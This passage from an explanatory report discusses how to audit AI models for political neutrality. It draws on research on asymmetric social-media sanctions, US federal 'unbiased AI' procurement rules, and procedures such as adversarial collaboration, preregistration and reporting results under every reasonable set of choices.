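R is perfectly even, but both sides would be better off with P or Q. Stray and colleagues' definition of neutrality avoids this outcome by first ruling out any response if another would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. It looks for balance only among the responses that remain. Applied to recall, this rule eliminates R but doesn't choose between P and Q. Q has the smaller gap, but the worse-off side gets 84% recall with P and 83% with Q. Stray and colleagues note that such criteria agree if one of the remaining options treats both sides exactly equally, but can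 disagree when only a few options are available.

### Equal rules and unequal suspensions

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a neutral rule can have very unequal results. The study followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

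The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the same 60 sites for trustworthiness. Both sets of ratings showed the difference, and MIT Sloan reports that it remained when only Republicans did the rating. A policy against sharing low-quality news would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters even if Twitter had enforced it evenly.

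A later study found a similar pattern using a different way of judging posts. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that flags a post as misleading when a diverse group of users agrees that it is. Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

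The lesson applies well to the number of texts that a model assigns to each side. If a model labels more posts pro-A than pro-B, there may simply be more pro-A posts. The lesson applies less well to recall gaps. Suspension rates compare all users in each group, whatever they shared, whereas recall compares the model's answers with the correct ones. A recall gap therefore means that the model missed a larger share of one side's texts, although harder language in those texts may explain why.

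The analogy is also weak because a platform can reasonably object to people sharing unreliable news, but B's supporters do nothing wrong by being sarcastic. The difference in behaviour is therefore a poorer justification for misreading them. Balanced raters can also agree on which sites are unreliable without settling whether unreliable news is what a platform should punish. A policy against a different kind of content could penalise the other side more.

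The study's users were not representative of Americans, and its main sample came from one platform and one election, although the researchers found similar sharing patterns in seven other datasets. They say their analysis doesn't rule out bias by the platforms. Unequal suspensions could result from either biased or unbiased enforcement, so they can't show which occurred.

### "Unbiased AI" in US federal contracts

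The US government requires the AI models it buys to be politically neutral, without specifying how to measure neutrality. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

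The order defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", but not "neutral", "partisan" or "ideological". Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from ideological dogmas would mean in practice. The order also fails the name-swapping test, because it gives an example of a dogma associated with the left and none associated with the right. Its defenders could reply that it responds to particular incidents, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. That would explain the example, but it wouldn't make the rule symmetric.

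In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), a memo on how agencies should apply the order. It repeats the order's two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests using paired prompts on political topics. The memo doesn't set a measure, a maximum gap or a list of issues. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting companies evaluate themselves.

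This flexibility was deliberate, since the order says the guidance should avoid being too prescriptive. It spares the government from choosing an official definition of left and right. But two companies could make opposite choices about an issue like tariffs and both report that their models are unbiased.

The memo applies to any language model that an agency buys, whatever its use, apart from national security systems, so it would cover a model that sorts public comments on a proposed regulation into support and opposition. It does not require the seller to show that the model recognises both sides equally well. An accidental recall gap would not breach the ban on intentionally encoded judgments, although an agency could argue that misread comments violate the truth-seeking principle.

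The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal purchases, has been writing more detailed contract terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the two principles and allowed the government to run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks. The government would have had to reveal those benchmarks only if it used the results to take action against a contractor.

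Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued a policy for new contracts on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the policy took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested.

Developers can't train a model to pass a secret benchmark, but secrecy also hides the political choices in the test. An agency could keep most of the benefit of secrecy by withholding only the test texts and publishing its issues, groupings, weights and definition of "neutral".

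### Procedures for contested choices

Auditors can't remove every judgment from a test, but they can disclose the judgments and stop one side from making them all. A simple first step is to let supporters of each side nominate targets and wording. One side might propose "abortion bans" and the other "legal protection for unborn children". The auditors then run the test with both. If recall on one side drops by 10 points when the target is in the other side's words, that is a useful finding about the model.

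If each side nominates its own texts, someone must decide who speaks for that side, and activists may choose wording that ordinary supporters would never use. Each side also has an incentive to nominate its own hardest texts, which would make the model look biased against it. It is safer to let the sides choose the names and targets and then draw the texts at random from a source that both accept. Stray and colleagues instead based their questions on established opinion surveys, which prevents strategic nominations but leaves the wording to pollsters.

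A further step is for researchers who expect opposite results to design the test together and agree in advance on what would change their minds, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. It works best when both camps have members willing to cooperate, but it can fail people outside those camps. For example, the two largest political parties might agree on a test that ignores every smaller party.

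There is some evidence that opponents can agree on what counts as fair. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans state their positions on political issues and rate AI responses to questions about them. Responses that gave each side a short paragraph received similar approval from both, with an average difference below 5%. Approving of a paragraph is much easier than approving of an audit that may embarrass your side, so this shows only that agreement on an audit is plausible. An auditor could ask supporters of both sides to rate the design of a test, and should do so before anyone has seen the results.

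Preregistration, which means publishing the choices before running the test, stops an auditor from calculating all four gaps in the tariff example and reporting only the one they like. It doesn't make the published choices neutral. It also gives less protection when the model has already been tested elsewhere, because an auditor who knows that the model does badly on posts supporting tariffs can predict how each grouping will affect the result.

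Reporting the results under every reasonable set of choices is the most informative procedure. Two groupings, two weightings, three definitions of neutral and two sets of names give 24 gaps. If all 24 favour the same side by more than the agreed margin, the disagreement over choices matters little. In the tariff example, the four gaps run from −6 to +14 points, so the auditor should report the gap on each issue and say that the overall direction depends on the grouping and weights. Stray and colleagues did a limited version of this and found similar results with other formulas for balance and other questions about response quality.

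The auditor should not average the 24 gaps, because the average depends on how many versions of each choice the auditor happened to include. For the same reason, finding that 20 of 24 analyses favour the left doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that the model does. Somebody also has to decide which choices are reasonable. One solution is to let each side add choices, with a written reason, but not remove the other side's. An absurd addition would then widen the range of results, but readers could see who proposed it and what the range would be without it.
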